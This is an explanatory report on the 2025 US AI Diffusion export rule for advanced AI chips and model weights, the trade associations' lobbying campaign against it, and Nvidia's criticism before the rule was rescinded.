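# The Trade Association Campaign Against the US AI Diffusion Export Rule, 2024–2025

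## The AI Diffusion rule and the groups that opposed it

The AI Diffusion rule was a US regulation on exports of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule required a government licence by default to ship these chips anywhere in the world, exempted most buyers in 18 trusted destinations, and capped how much computing power most other countries could acquire. Trade associations for chip makers and technology companies tried to stop the rule before it was issued, then asked the Trump administration to reconsider it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence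 Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

### What BIS does, and the problem it saw

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US controls on exports with both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its powers also cover certain foreign-made products, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the BIS press release that accompanied the rule. That matters for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of those that American companies design.

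An exporter looks up a product on BIS's control list and checks whether shipping it to the destination requires a licence. If it does, the exporter looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for shipments that meet set conditions. If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS decides under a published policy that favours either approval or denial.

BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect when the agency issues it, and the public comments afterwards. Federal agencies usually publish a proposal and collect public comments before they write a final rule. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from this process, so BIS could lawfully skip it, but the associations objected that it should not have.

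The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, which was also the last day for comments, or with a few security requirements until 15 January 2026. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies could use the new licence exceptions immediately.

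BIS described a gap in its existing chip controls. It had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and a year later it extended the controls to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they bought the chips. Under these rules, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country already needed a licence, but BIS did not routinely see sales in countries where ordinary buyers needed none. In the AI Diffusion rule, it cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in such countries, but it did not estimate how many chips they had obtained. Leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025), who wanted "a global answer", had described the same practice in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 2 January, as well as the renting of computing power from cloud services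 outside China.

BIS also wanted the very large chip clusters needed to train the most capable AI models to be in the United States and closely allied countries. This second aim explains why the rule reached so far beyond smuggling. Earlier controls had kept even small numbers of chips from particular military and intelligence services, while the new rule limited large numbers of chips almost everywhere. A huge data centre in a friendly but less trusted country would therefore need scrutiny even if none of its chips were ever smuggled out.

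### How the rule worked

BIS began with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and computers containing them. It measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and was high enough relative to the chip's area. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as many gaming cards, could still go to most of the world under an older exception, which BIS widened.

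BIS then sorted destinations into three groups, which lawyers and lobbyists called tiers.

Tier 1 held 18 trusted destinations besides the United States. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Spain, Italy, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers there generally needed no licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them enough computing power to train a model that the rule controlled. The buyer and its ultimate parent also had to have their headquarters in Tier 1, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the exception.

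Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its existing restrictions on chips for these destinations.

All other countries were in Tier 2, including India, Brazil, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), which represents chip makers, said that "more than twenty" NATO allies were in Tier 2. The correct figure is 19 of NATO's 32 members, which is still more than half the alliance.

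BIS would apply a presumption of approval to licence applications for a Tier 2 country until the chips licensed to that country from 2025 to 2027 reached the country cap of 790 million TPP. It would deny applications beyond the cap. The cap was the same for every Tier 2 country regardless of size, though a government could as much as double its own by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. Chips that failed or left the country no longer counted towards the cap.

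Small orders did not count against a country's cap. Any buyer outside Tier 3 whose parent company was also outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence. The limit applied to the buyer's combined purchases from all sellers, and the buyer had to certify that it was within the limit. The exception did not cover sales through distributors.

These quantities are easier to grasp as numbers of chips. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training large models at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing the country cap by 15,800 gives 50,000 H100s, and dividing the small-order limit gives about 1,700. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same totals for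 unnamed "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, such as the H100).

| Provision | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap at its maximum, with government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
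| National validated end user, per company per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Because BIS counted computing power, a country that bought faster chips would reach its cap with fewer of them.

The last two rows of the table cover the validated end user scheme, the main way for a company to build at scale in Tier 2. A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips at its data centres without a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to meet demanding conditions on computer security, staff vetting, ownership and supply chains. Approved companies' chips did not count against the country cap.

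BIS offered two versions of validated end user status. Any company headquartered outside Tier 3 could apply for the national version, which gave it a separate chip allowance in each country where it was approved. The allowances rose in steps until 2027, and BIS set them about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Because each approved company had its own allowance, a Tier 2 country hosting several of them could end up with many times its country cap of 50,000 chips.

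Companies headquartered in the United States or elsewhere in Tier 1 could instead seek universal status, a single approval to build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. BIS required such a company to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1, including the United States, and to place no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 at home and could place at most 250,000 across Tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there. The 70,000 limit was higher than the cap for all unapproved buyers in that country combined.

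Finally, the rule controlled the export of model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish them, if training had taken 10^26 or more computational operations. By default, it would deny applications to export them outside Tier 1. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 or the United States could still store such weights anywhere outside Tier 3 if they met security conditions. BIS exempted all open models, and also any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasoning that there was little reason to steal it. The rule did not add restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a customer in a Tier 2 country could use the most advanced American models without holding their weights.

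### The associations and their interests

Nine trade associations signed one or both of two joint letters against the rule. Five signed the first, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), while BIS was still drafting:

- SIA, whose members account for 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and which also counts nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms among them, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025).
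- The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a broad technology group. Freifeld, in *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*, a Reuters report, names Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among the companies it represents.
- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which speaks for internet, computing and telecommunications firms.
- TechNet, a network of technology chief executives and senior executives.
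- The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose members sell software, data and information services.

SIA and ITI also signed the second letter, the National Foreign Trade Council's (NFTC's) *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025). NFTC, which lobbies for American companies that trade abroad, signed it too, as did the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), the Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council, and SEMI, the association of companies that supply chip factories with equipment and materials.

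The companies behind these names stood to lose different things. The country cap would force chip makers to turn away some creditworthy buyers. The placement limits would constrain the overseas expansion of large American cloud companies, which buy chips and rent out their computing power. But universal status would also give those companies a way around the country cap that was unavailable to cloud companies with headquarters in India or Brazil. Data Center Dynamics' *Tech trade bodies caution Biden against implementing AI chip gatekeeping rule* described the plan as one to make American technology giants the world's gatekeepers for AI chips.

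In its formal comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) wrote that the universal scheme "appears to be designed to create a global oligopoly" of a few large cloud providers, at the expense of smaller American ones. It warned that a single large provider could use up a whole country's cap. It added that foreign users can obtain AI computing power without holding a chip, by means that chip companies cannot control. SIA did not name cloud rental, but that is the obvious example, and the remark pointed regulators towards the cloud providers' business.

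The prospect of favoured status did not win the cloud industry's support for the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, called it "the Mother of All Regulations" for commercial cloud computing in a blog post that Freifeld quoted. CCIA (2025) complained that American firms would find it harder to put advanced chips in data centres abroad, which is more a concern for cloud companies than for chip sellers. The position of any single cloud giant is harder to determine from these documents. In a letter on another subject later that year, ITI (2025) described itself as driven by consensus and said it was giving its members' collective opinion, "not the position of any one company". What it wrote about the AI Diffusion rule likewise cannot be taken as the position of any one member.

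Not every association rejected the entire rule. TechNet (2025) asked the new administration to keep several parts, including the exceptions for Tier 1 and for chips being manufactured, and the leniency for small purchases. It did not include the validated end user scheme among the parts to keep.

### The campaign's documents

The main documents date from December 2024 to April 2025. Sources disagree on the date of one of them, ITI's letter to Raimondo. Fox News' *Biden looks to limit AI product exports* dates it to Monday, which would be 6 January. Reuters dated it Tuesday, 7 January, and is the better source because it obtained a copy. The confusion may have arisen because the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) issued a statement that Monday, as its *Latest News* page confirms.

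- 20 December 2024: TechNet, CCIA, ITI, SIA and SIIA write to the White House chief of staff, Jeffrey Zients, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, asking them to reconsider.
- 6 January 2025: SIA publicly asks the administration to issue a proposed rule or leave the matter to its successor.
- 7 January 2025: ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, writes to Raimondo with a similar request for a proposal in place of a binding rule.
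- 13 January 2025: SIA says it is "deeply disappointed" on the day BIS releases the rule.
- 13 January 2025: ITI, NAM, NFTC, SEMI, SIA and the Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council ask President Biden to stop issuing last-minute export rules.
- 20 March 2025: TechNet asks the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to review the rule.
- 15 April 2025: SIA files its formal comments with BIS, a month before the deadline, and calls for "a significant rethink".

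These public arguments do not show how much the associations spent opposing the rule. US law requires organisations that lobby to report their activity every quarter, including the issues they raised and the agencies they contacted. But each organisation reports a single spending total for all issues, so even a filing that named the AI Diffusion rule would not show what the association spent opposing it.

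## Complaints about how the rule was written and how it would work

The associations complained that BIS had written the AI Diffusion rule in a hurry without properly consulting industry, and that the rule was too complicated for exporters to follow or officials to administer. Neither complaint depended on a forecast about foreign competitors. The two are connected, because if BIS went without useful advice, the rule should contain mistakes that the advice would have caught. SIA's comments of April 2025 give the most detailed list of possible mistakes.

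### Haste, consultation and the law

Five associations objected to how the rule was being made in the SIIA letter of 20 December 2024, though they knew of the rule only from reports. Six associations raised similar objections in the NFTC letter to President Biden of 13 January 2025. Between them, the signatories said that BIS had published no proposal, had not properly consulted industry, was acting in the last days of an administration, and had reportedly classed the rule as economically minor.

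Nobody disputes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued neither a proposed rule nor an advance notice, which an agency uses to ask the public for data before drafting a rule. The exemption in section 1762(a) of the Export Control Reform Act let BIS skip both, and the agency still relies on that section, for example in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

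The associations told Biden that his administration was abandoning "time-honored regulatory norms", but they did not claim that BIS had broken the law. They wrongly called this unprecedented. BIS had also issued its main chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 as interim final rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for chip factories (the "foundry rule") published a day after the AI Diffusion rule, recounts that history. The Trump administration continued the practice with its chip rule of November 2026, an interim final rule that took effect on the day of publication, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

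A narrower version of the complaint is more convincing. The earlier controls applied mainly to China and other destinations that the US government considered risky. The AI Diffusion rule applied almost everywhere, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had more to learn about ordinary buyers and could do more damage if it made a mistake. BIS came close to admitting this when it explained that it was delaying the compliance date because the rule placed new worldwide requirements on a rapidly developing industry.

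That delay was the Biden administration's main answer to the charge that it had rushed the rule. Companies had 120 days from publication to study the rule and comment on it before they had to comply with most of it. BIS allowed 15 days for the foundry rule. The associations' complaint to Biden about hasty rules that "call for immediate compliance" did not fit the AI Diffusion rule.

The 120-day comment period closed on 15 May, the same day companies had to start complying, so BIS had no time to read the last comments and correct the rule before then. SIA filed a month early to give the new administration time to act. The Federal Register's database lists 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS did sometimes act on comments after a rule was in force, but slowly. It issued the foundry rule more than two years after the October 2022 controls, and described it as an answer to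 a common request in comments on those controls and later rules.

Whether BIS consulted industry is harder to settle, partly because the associations described the failure differently each time. In December they said that "meaningful and substantive" engagement was lacking, and in January that BIS had not consulted industry or academia. By April SIA said only that there had been no "formal" consultation, which does not rule out informal conversations. BIS described a year of study with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. It also said that officials had talked to technical experts, but did not name them or say whether any worked for chip companies. BIS held a public briefing, scheduled for 15 January, two days after the rule took effect (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

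The associations also objected to the timing because any mistakes would fall to a new administration that "had no hand in developing" the rules. That was true, but the compliance date gave the new officials nearly four months to change or drop the AI Diffusion rule before companies had to follow most of it, and they could use the same exemption from notice and comment that had let Biden's officials move quickly. The associations asked Biden to immediately stop issuing such rules, but BIS published the foundry rule three days later.

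In December the five associations wrote that, as they understood it, the rule was labeled "not economically significant". They objected that the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold in Executive Order 14094, which Biden had issued in 2023, and that a rule above the threshold would need public participation.

The Federal Register entry marks the published rule as significant. It also lists a spring 2025 agenda item for rescinding the rule as "Other Significant", the category for significant rules below the economic threshold. Both classifications are consistent with what the associations had heard, although the second applies to the repeal.

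The associations cited the size of the industry, but the threshold applies to a rule's yearly effect on the economy. The rule could still easily have crossed it. At $25,000 each, towards the low end of reported prices for an H100, 8,000 lost sales a year would come to $200 million, though a chip maker that could sell the same chips to someone else would lose much less. The economic label would have required a formal assessment of costs and benefits, which the associations could then have contested. It would not have forced BIS to publish a proposal, because the exemption in the 2018 Act would still have applied.

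### Caps, cloud companies and BIS's workload

In its comments of 15 April, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the country cap gave India the same quota as Luxembourg. India has about 1.45 billion people, so its cap worked out at one H100 for every 29,000 people, compared with one for every 13 in Luxembourg. SIA predicted that companies would apply for licences early and request more chips than they needed, partly to keep them from rivals. The counting method would have encouraged this, because BIS would count computing power when it issued a licence, according to the archived regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. A company could therefore hold part of a country's quota with an unused licence.

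There was some logic to giving countries an equal cap, because BIS was worried about large clusters, and 50,000 chips can train the same model in Luxembourg as in India. The White House presented the cap as an allowance for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses outside the validated end user scheme, which large data centres were supposed to use. India could have obtained most of its chips through the scheme, so the cap would have hurt it most if BIS approved few companies or approved them slowly.

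The scheme also answers much of SIA's warning that a single large cloud provider could use up a country's cap, since approved companies' chips did not count against it. A provider could exhaust the cap only by buying under ordinary licences, because BIS had refused it validated status or it had not yet obtained it. BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days. But a company with that status also had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a data centre in a new location, so a provider that needed chips sooner might still have sought an ordinary licence.

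SIA's charge that the scheme would create an oligopoly depends on the largest providers getting approved. National status could bring extra conditions in each country, and both versions of the status required compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Large providers can spread such costs over many data centres. Smaller American providers would find that harder, and without approval they would have to compete for chips under the cap.

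This is a plausible account of who would gain, but SIA offered no evidence for its suggestion that BIS intended that result. The oligopoly warning is also hard to reconcile with the warning about one company filling a cap, because a large cloud company with approval would not use up any of the cap, and one without approval would have no special privilege.

The scheme would have constrained even the companies it favoured. SIA complained that it tied American providers' growth abroad to their growth at home without helping them build there. The effect was strongest at the 7% limit on the share of a company's computing power in any one Tier 2 country. A company at that limit would have to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each additional chip it installed in that country.

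SIA doubted that BIS had the resources to administer the rule, especially while the federal government was cutting staff. The December letter had raised the same doubt about resources. The doubt is reasonable but hard to assess, because neither document gives figures for BIS's staff or the number of licence applications it could expect. BIS had created exceptions so that low-risk sales would not need a licence, but these also required paperwork. For small orders, exporters had to email BIS a copy of the buyer's certificate within 30 days of shipment, and buyers had to email BIS when they reached the yearly limit.

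*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also found that the AI Diffusion rule imposed significant compliance burdens on exporters and data centres. But it credited the validated end user scheme with closing loopholes that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. Some of the paperwork was therefore needed to give BIS information it had lacked.

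In December, the associations complained that exporters would need to add up worldwide sales, including their foreign competitors' sales, to know whether a cap was full. That complaint no longer applied to the published rule, in which BIS took over the count and promised to post running totals online. For small orders, the buyer had to keep count. TechNet (2025) nevertheless repeated the complaint to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in March, in almost the same words.

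### Counting the same chips three times

SIA argued that the same computing power would count against a country cap at each stage of a chip's production. A foundry prints many chips on a silicon wafer, which is cut into individual pieces, called dies. Another company, often in another country, then packages and tests the dies. SIA's argument rested on the foundry rule, under which BIS presumed that logic-chip wafers and dies made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process were controlled data-centre chips, unless the companies involved could show otherwise.

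SIA described a hypothetical batch of chips with an actual capacity of 0.9 million TPP, equal to about 57 H100s. The batch passes through several countries, and the counted total reaches 2.7 million TPP, which is consistent with three countries each counting the full 0.9 million. SIA concluded that countries with large foundry or packaging industries would exceed their caps because of chips that were only passing through.

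The rule did not limit the combined total of 2.7 million, since each cap covered one country and Tier 1 chip-making centres such as Taiwan and South Korea had no cap. The caps could have harmed a Tier 2 packaging centre such as Malaysia, which handles far more chips than it keeps. But BIS's manufacturing exception allowed shipments without a licence to private companies in Tier 1 and Tier 2 for development, production or storage, provided that the final customers were not in Tier 3. BIS counted only licensed chips towards the caps, so shipments under this exception would not have counted. SIA discussed the exception elsewhere in its comments but did not explain why it would not solve the problem.

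The exception might not have covered every wafer. It excluded companies controlled by foreign governments, and BIS narrowed it further in the foundry rule, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's alert *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

SIA had a stronger case in a related example. If a chip's designer was not on BIS's approved list, the foundry could not rely on the designer's specifications. It would then have no way to calculate the TPP, which it needed for a licence application and BIS needed for the cap. BIS's own findings in the foundry rule support SIA here. BIS noted that contracts could prevent foundries from analysing design files, and that a chip's performance can be hard to judge even from the file.

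Several of SIA's smaller complaints look like drafting errors that a proposed rule could have exposed:

- The manufacturing exception covered production but not repair or refurbishment, which export regulations class as "use". Companies might therefore need licences to repair chips that they could make without one.
- The exception for small orders excluded sales through distributors, even when the manufacturer knew the final customer. SIA said that suppliers of data-centre equipment usually do, because they have to match the product to the site's networking and power.
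- BIS defined "ultimate consignee" as the buyer's ultimate parent company for small orders, while the same term elsewhere in its regulations means the party abroad that receives the goods. The new definition would stop a company from multiplying its allowance through subsidiaries, but a new term would have done that without the confusion.

SIA also said the small-order limit was already out of date. Some of its members' products had become nearly four times as powerful in two years. At that rate, an allowance of 1,700 H100s would cover about 425 of the newer chips. BIS had raised the allowance for national validated end users eightfold between early 2025 and 2027 but kept the yearly limit for small buyers flat.

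These points are the best evidence that BIS would have benefited from consulting earlier, though it could have fixed all of them by amendment and kept the caps. Elsewhere, SIA overstated its case by complaining that the rule reached consumer products such as gaming hardware without mentioning at that point the exception that covered many gaming cards.

### What the associations wanted instead

SIA wanted BIS to drop the new tiers and use its existing country groups, in particular A:5 and A:6, which SIA described as low-risk. SIA found it inexplicable that so many NATO allies, including Poland and Czechia, were in Tier 2.

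SIA's remedy, however, would have extended far beyond NATO. Using the existing groups would have removed the cap from India, the most populous country in Tier 2, which has been in group A:5 since 2018. BIS had set stricter conditions for Tier 1, looking for governments with measures against chip diversion and an environment where companies would use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests.

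SIA offered four principles for any replacement rule. The government should keep the United States ahead in designing and making AI chips, and avoid giving customers a reason to buy foreign alternatives. It should base controls on accurate data, including a verifiable check on whether comparable foreign chips were available in sufficient quantity. The controls should also be simple for companies to follow and BIS to enforce. SIA did not propose a different cap or another way to limit large clusters abroad. The check on foreign chips would have mattered most in practice, because finding plenty of good substitutes would count against almost any restriction.

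TechNet's letter was more specific and closer to a request for amendments. Besides the leniency for allies, manufacturing and small purchases, TechNet wanted BIS to keep the rule's country-based approach and its changes to the older exceptions for less sensitive chips. It also asked for agreements that would give other governments more computing power in return for security commitments. The rule already let governments double their country's cap this way, so TechNet was asking BIS to expand an approach it had already adopted. TechNet also wanted more money for BIS and better tracking of chips around the world.

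Some of TechNet's requests were unclear or hard to reconcile. It wanted security standards in place of "arbitrary computing power thresholds", but leniency for small purchases requires some kind of threshold. It also asked BIS to stop distinguishing between open and closed AI models, but did not say whether BIS should lift the controls on closed models or extend them to open ones.

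## The claim that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, and Nvidia's criticism

SIA wanted officials to check for foreign substitutes because the associations' main argument depended on them. If the United States rationed its chips, they argued, other countries would buy Chinese ones. The argument has four steps:

1. The caps would leave Tier 2 buyers wanting more chips than American companies could sell them.
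2. Chinese suppliers would be able to meet that demand.
3. Buyers who switched to Chinese technology would stay with it.
4. The United States would lose both revenue and influence.

In the SIIA letter of December 2024, the five associations argued briefly that countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East might see the caps as an attempt to hold them back, and turn to "Chinese state-linked companies eager to fill the void". They said this would "cede the market" for important digital infrastructure to US adversaries. They gave no sales figures, no estimate of Chinese production and no example of a buyer planning to switch.

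On 13 January, CCIA said more cautiously that obstacles to American products "may incentivize" adversaries and other competitors to fill the gap. SIA's chief executive, John Neuffer, said the rule meant "ceding strategic markets to our competitors" (Dangor, 2025, *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return*). Oracle and Microsoft, which made the argument in their own names, provided most of the detail.

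### Unmet demand and Chinese supply

The claim about unmet demand has the best support, because it follows partly from the rule's terms, under which BIS would deny licence applications once a country reached its cap. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) valued an order of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million. At that price, the three-year cap of 50,000 chips was worth roughly $1.2 billion. Most Tier 2 countries were unlikely to spend that much, but a few were likely to. Goldman's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (2025) reported that Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia were already investing in enormous data centres.

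In February 2025, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* said that customers in Tier 2 countries already worried that they would be unable to buy enough American computing power later, a worry that could arise even in countries far below their caps. Microsoft named no such customer, and it had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centres in Poland, a Tier 2 country. Still, a company planning a data centre to last ten years had reason to be concerned that BIS had set quotas only until 2027.

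In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle's Glueck (2025) made the far larger claim that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80% and "hand it to the Chinese". He cited a newspaper article but showed no calculation. The figure is hard to believe, since BIS put no country cap on sales in the United States or Tier 1, and approved companies could buy outside the caps in Tier 2.

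The weakest step in the argument is the claim that Chinese suppliers could fill the gap. Glueck (2024) defended it in the most technical detail, in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*. He argued that because AI chips work in parallel, a buyer can make up for weaker chips by installing more. He expected Huawei and Tencent to supply the capacity, Beijing to subsidise it and Alibaba to deploy it around the world.

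The argument is technically sound up to a point. By Anthropic's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second and Nvidia's GB200 performs 2,500 trillion. A buyer would need just over three of Huawei's chips to match one of Nvidia's, and would use about twice the electricity. A country with cheap power could accept that. In BIS's units, a 910C has about 12,500 TPP, so 63,000 of them would equal the country cap.

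Making enough chips was the harder problem. Anthropic, citing research from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put the yield of Huawei's 910B at 20%, meaning four in five chips were defective. Chinese companies also wanted more chips than they could get at home. Nvidia sold them the H20, a version of the H100 it had weakened to comply with export rules. Anthropic cited press reports that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s to China in 2024, for $12 billion, and that Chinese firms then ordered another 1.3 million before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025.

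Chinese companies were spending billions on Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip, so China probably had few good chips of its own to export. Some of these companies were stockpiling, though, and some may have preferred Nvidia's software. Without the H20, Chinese companies would have needed even more of Huawei's output.

The opponents' best evidence on this point came from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. In *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) said that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to "scarce chips" and promising to build local data centres. This suggests that Beijing wanted the market, but Smith named no country or quantity, and the word "scarce" implies that China would have difficulty supplying the chips. He also predicted that Beijing would struggle to match the scale of American private investment.

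The December letter, CCIA, Oracle and Microsoft gave no estimate of how many AI chips Huawei could make or export in 2025, and neither did Anthropic. Later sales cannot fully settle the argument either, because BIS never enforced the caps and buyers never faced the choice the associations described. Chinese chip exports since then could show how much Huawei was able to sell abroad, but not how many buyers would have turned to it because of the caps.

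China could also gain ground without exporting chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the controls on closed models gave Tier 2 countries a reason to favour open ones, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were prolific producers of open models. Because a country can run a Chinese open model on Nvidia chips, this argument doesn't depend on how many chips Huawei can make, but it is more an objection to the controls on model weights than to the caps.

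### Lock-in, revenue and influence

Smith argued that a country that standardises on China's AI platform "likely will continue to rely on that platform", a point the December letter had only implied. He cited telecommunications as a precedent. American and European companies set the early international standards, but Huawei then sold subsidised equipment across the developing world, and that equipment became the backbone of many national networks. By 2020 the first Trump administration was struggling with the security consequences. Glueck cited the same precedent, writing that the United States had "handed" Africa's telecoms business to Huawei.

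Huawei's history suggests that buyers find infrastructure hard to replace. It is weaker evidence about the effect of export limits, because Smith and Glueck both attributed Huawei's success to cheap, subsidised equipment, and neither mentioned limits on its Western competitors' exports. Drones are a closer parallel. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that Chinese drones arguably spread worldwide because the United States had restricted exports of its own. But the parallel holds only if Chinese AI chips are available in quantity, as the drones were.

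Lock-in also favoured American suppliers in 2025, because a country that had used up its cap would already have 50,000 H100s and engineers who knew how to program them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek itself reportedly thought Chinese chips and software were years from being a viable alternative. Countries at their caps would more likely have added some Chinese chips than replaced their American ones.

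Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States, as Dangor noted, so it had a lot to lose if foreign sales fell. But in 2025 demand for advanced chips exceeded supply, and Anthropic expected the shortage to last for years. While the shortage lasted, if the cap blocked a sale to Saudi Arabia, Nvidia could sell the chip to a buyer in Texas instead. The caps would have cost Nvidia serious money only once supply caught up with demand.

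Microsoft made a different argument about revenue. It said that it needed data centres near its foreign customers to provide fast service, and that its ability to keep investing in the United States depended partly on exports. It also pointed to workers in Indiana who made the electrical generators for its Polish sites.

The rule's supporters and opponents both wanted American influence over the world's AI. The White House defended the rule by saying that the world's AI should run "on American rails", language similar to that in Oracle's posts. The two sides disagreed about whether conditions on access would strengthen that influence or drive customers away.

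### Nvidia's statement and Huang's remarks

Nvidia had usually left such arguments to its trade associations. According to Goldman, it spent just $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. Goldman called the company's response to the rule "unusually blunt". The associations were still petitioning officials, and on 12 January ITI's Jason Oxman wrote to congressional leaders asking them to overturn the rule if Trump did not. The next day Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, published a statement calling the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret".

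In Nvidia's statement, Finkle went further than the associations. He said the rule would do "nothing to enhance U.S. security" and that it covered technology already common in gaming PCs. He accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes". He also credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI and looked forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership". He warned of lost competitiveness but did not make the associations' central argument, that buyers would turn to Chinese chips.

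The gaming claim has a little truth in it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its threshold low enough that PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* said the rule might affect Nvidia's two fastest gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, though nothing slower. But BIS's widened exception for chips not meant for data centres covered such cards. A distributor could send gaming cards to Brazil without a licence and without using any of Brazil's cap, as long as the buyer had no parent company in Tier 3. Tom's Hardware's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales* took its list of affected products from Nvidia's own regulatory filing, and they were data-centre and workstation products such as the H100 and the RTX 6000 Ada.

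BIS exempted small orders because it was worried about large clusters. Finkle may have meant only that the underlying technology was too common to be dangerous, but that would not address BIS's concern.

Microsoft, which also opposed the caps, said that the security standards for data centres helped to reduce the risk of chips reaching China, so the claim that the rule did nothing for security goes too far. Finkle's criticism about the market was better supported, because BIS did set out to decide where companies built data centres. Anthropic praised BIS for this, saying that the rule would ensure that construction took place "in America and by American firms".

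Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took up the criticism in May 2025, after the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. He said there was no evidence of Nvidia's chips being diverted to China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). In Taipei a few days later, he called the assumptions behind the rule "fundamentally flawed" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025, *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs*). He also said the United States should "maximize and accelerate our diffusion, not limit it" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

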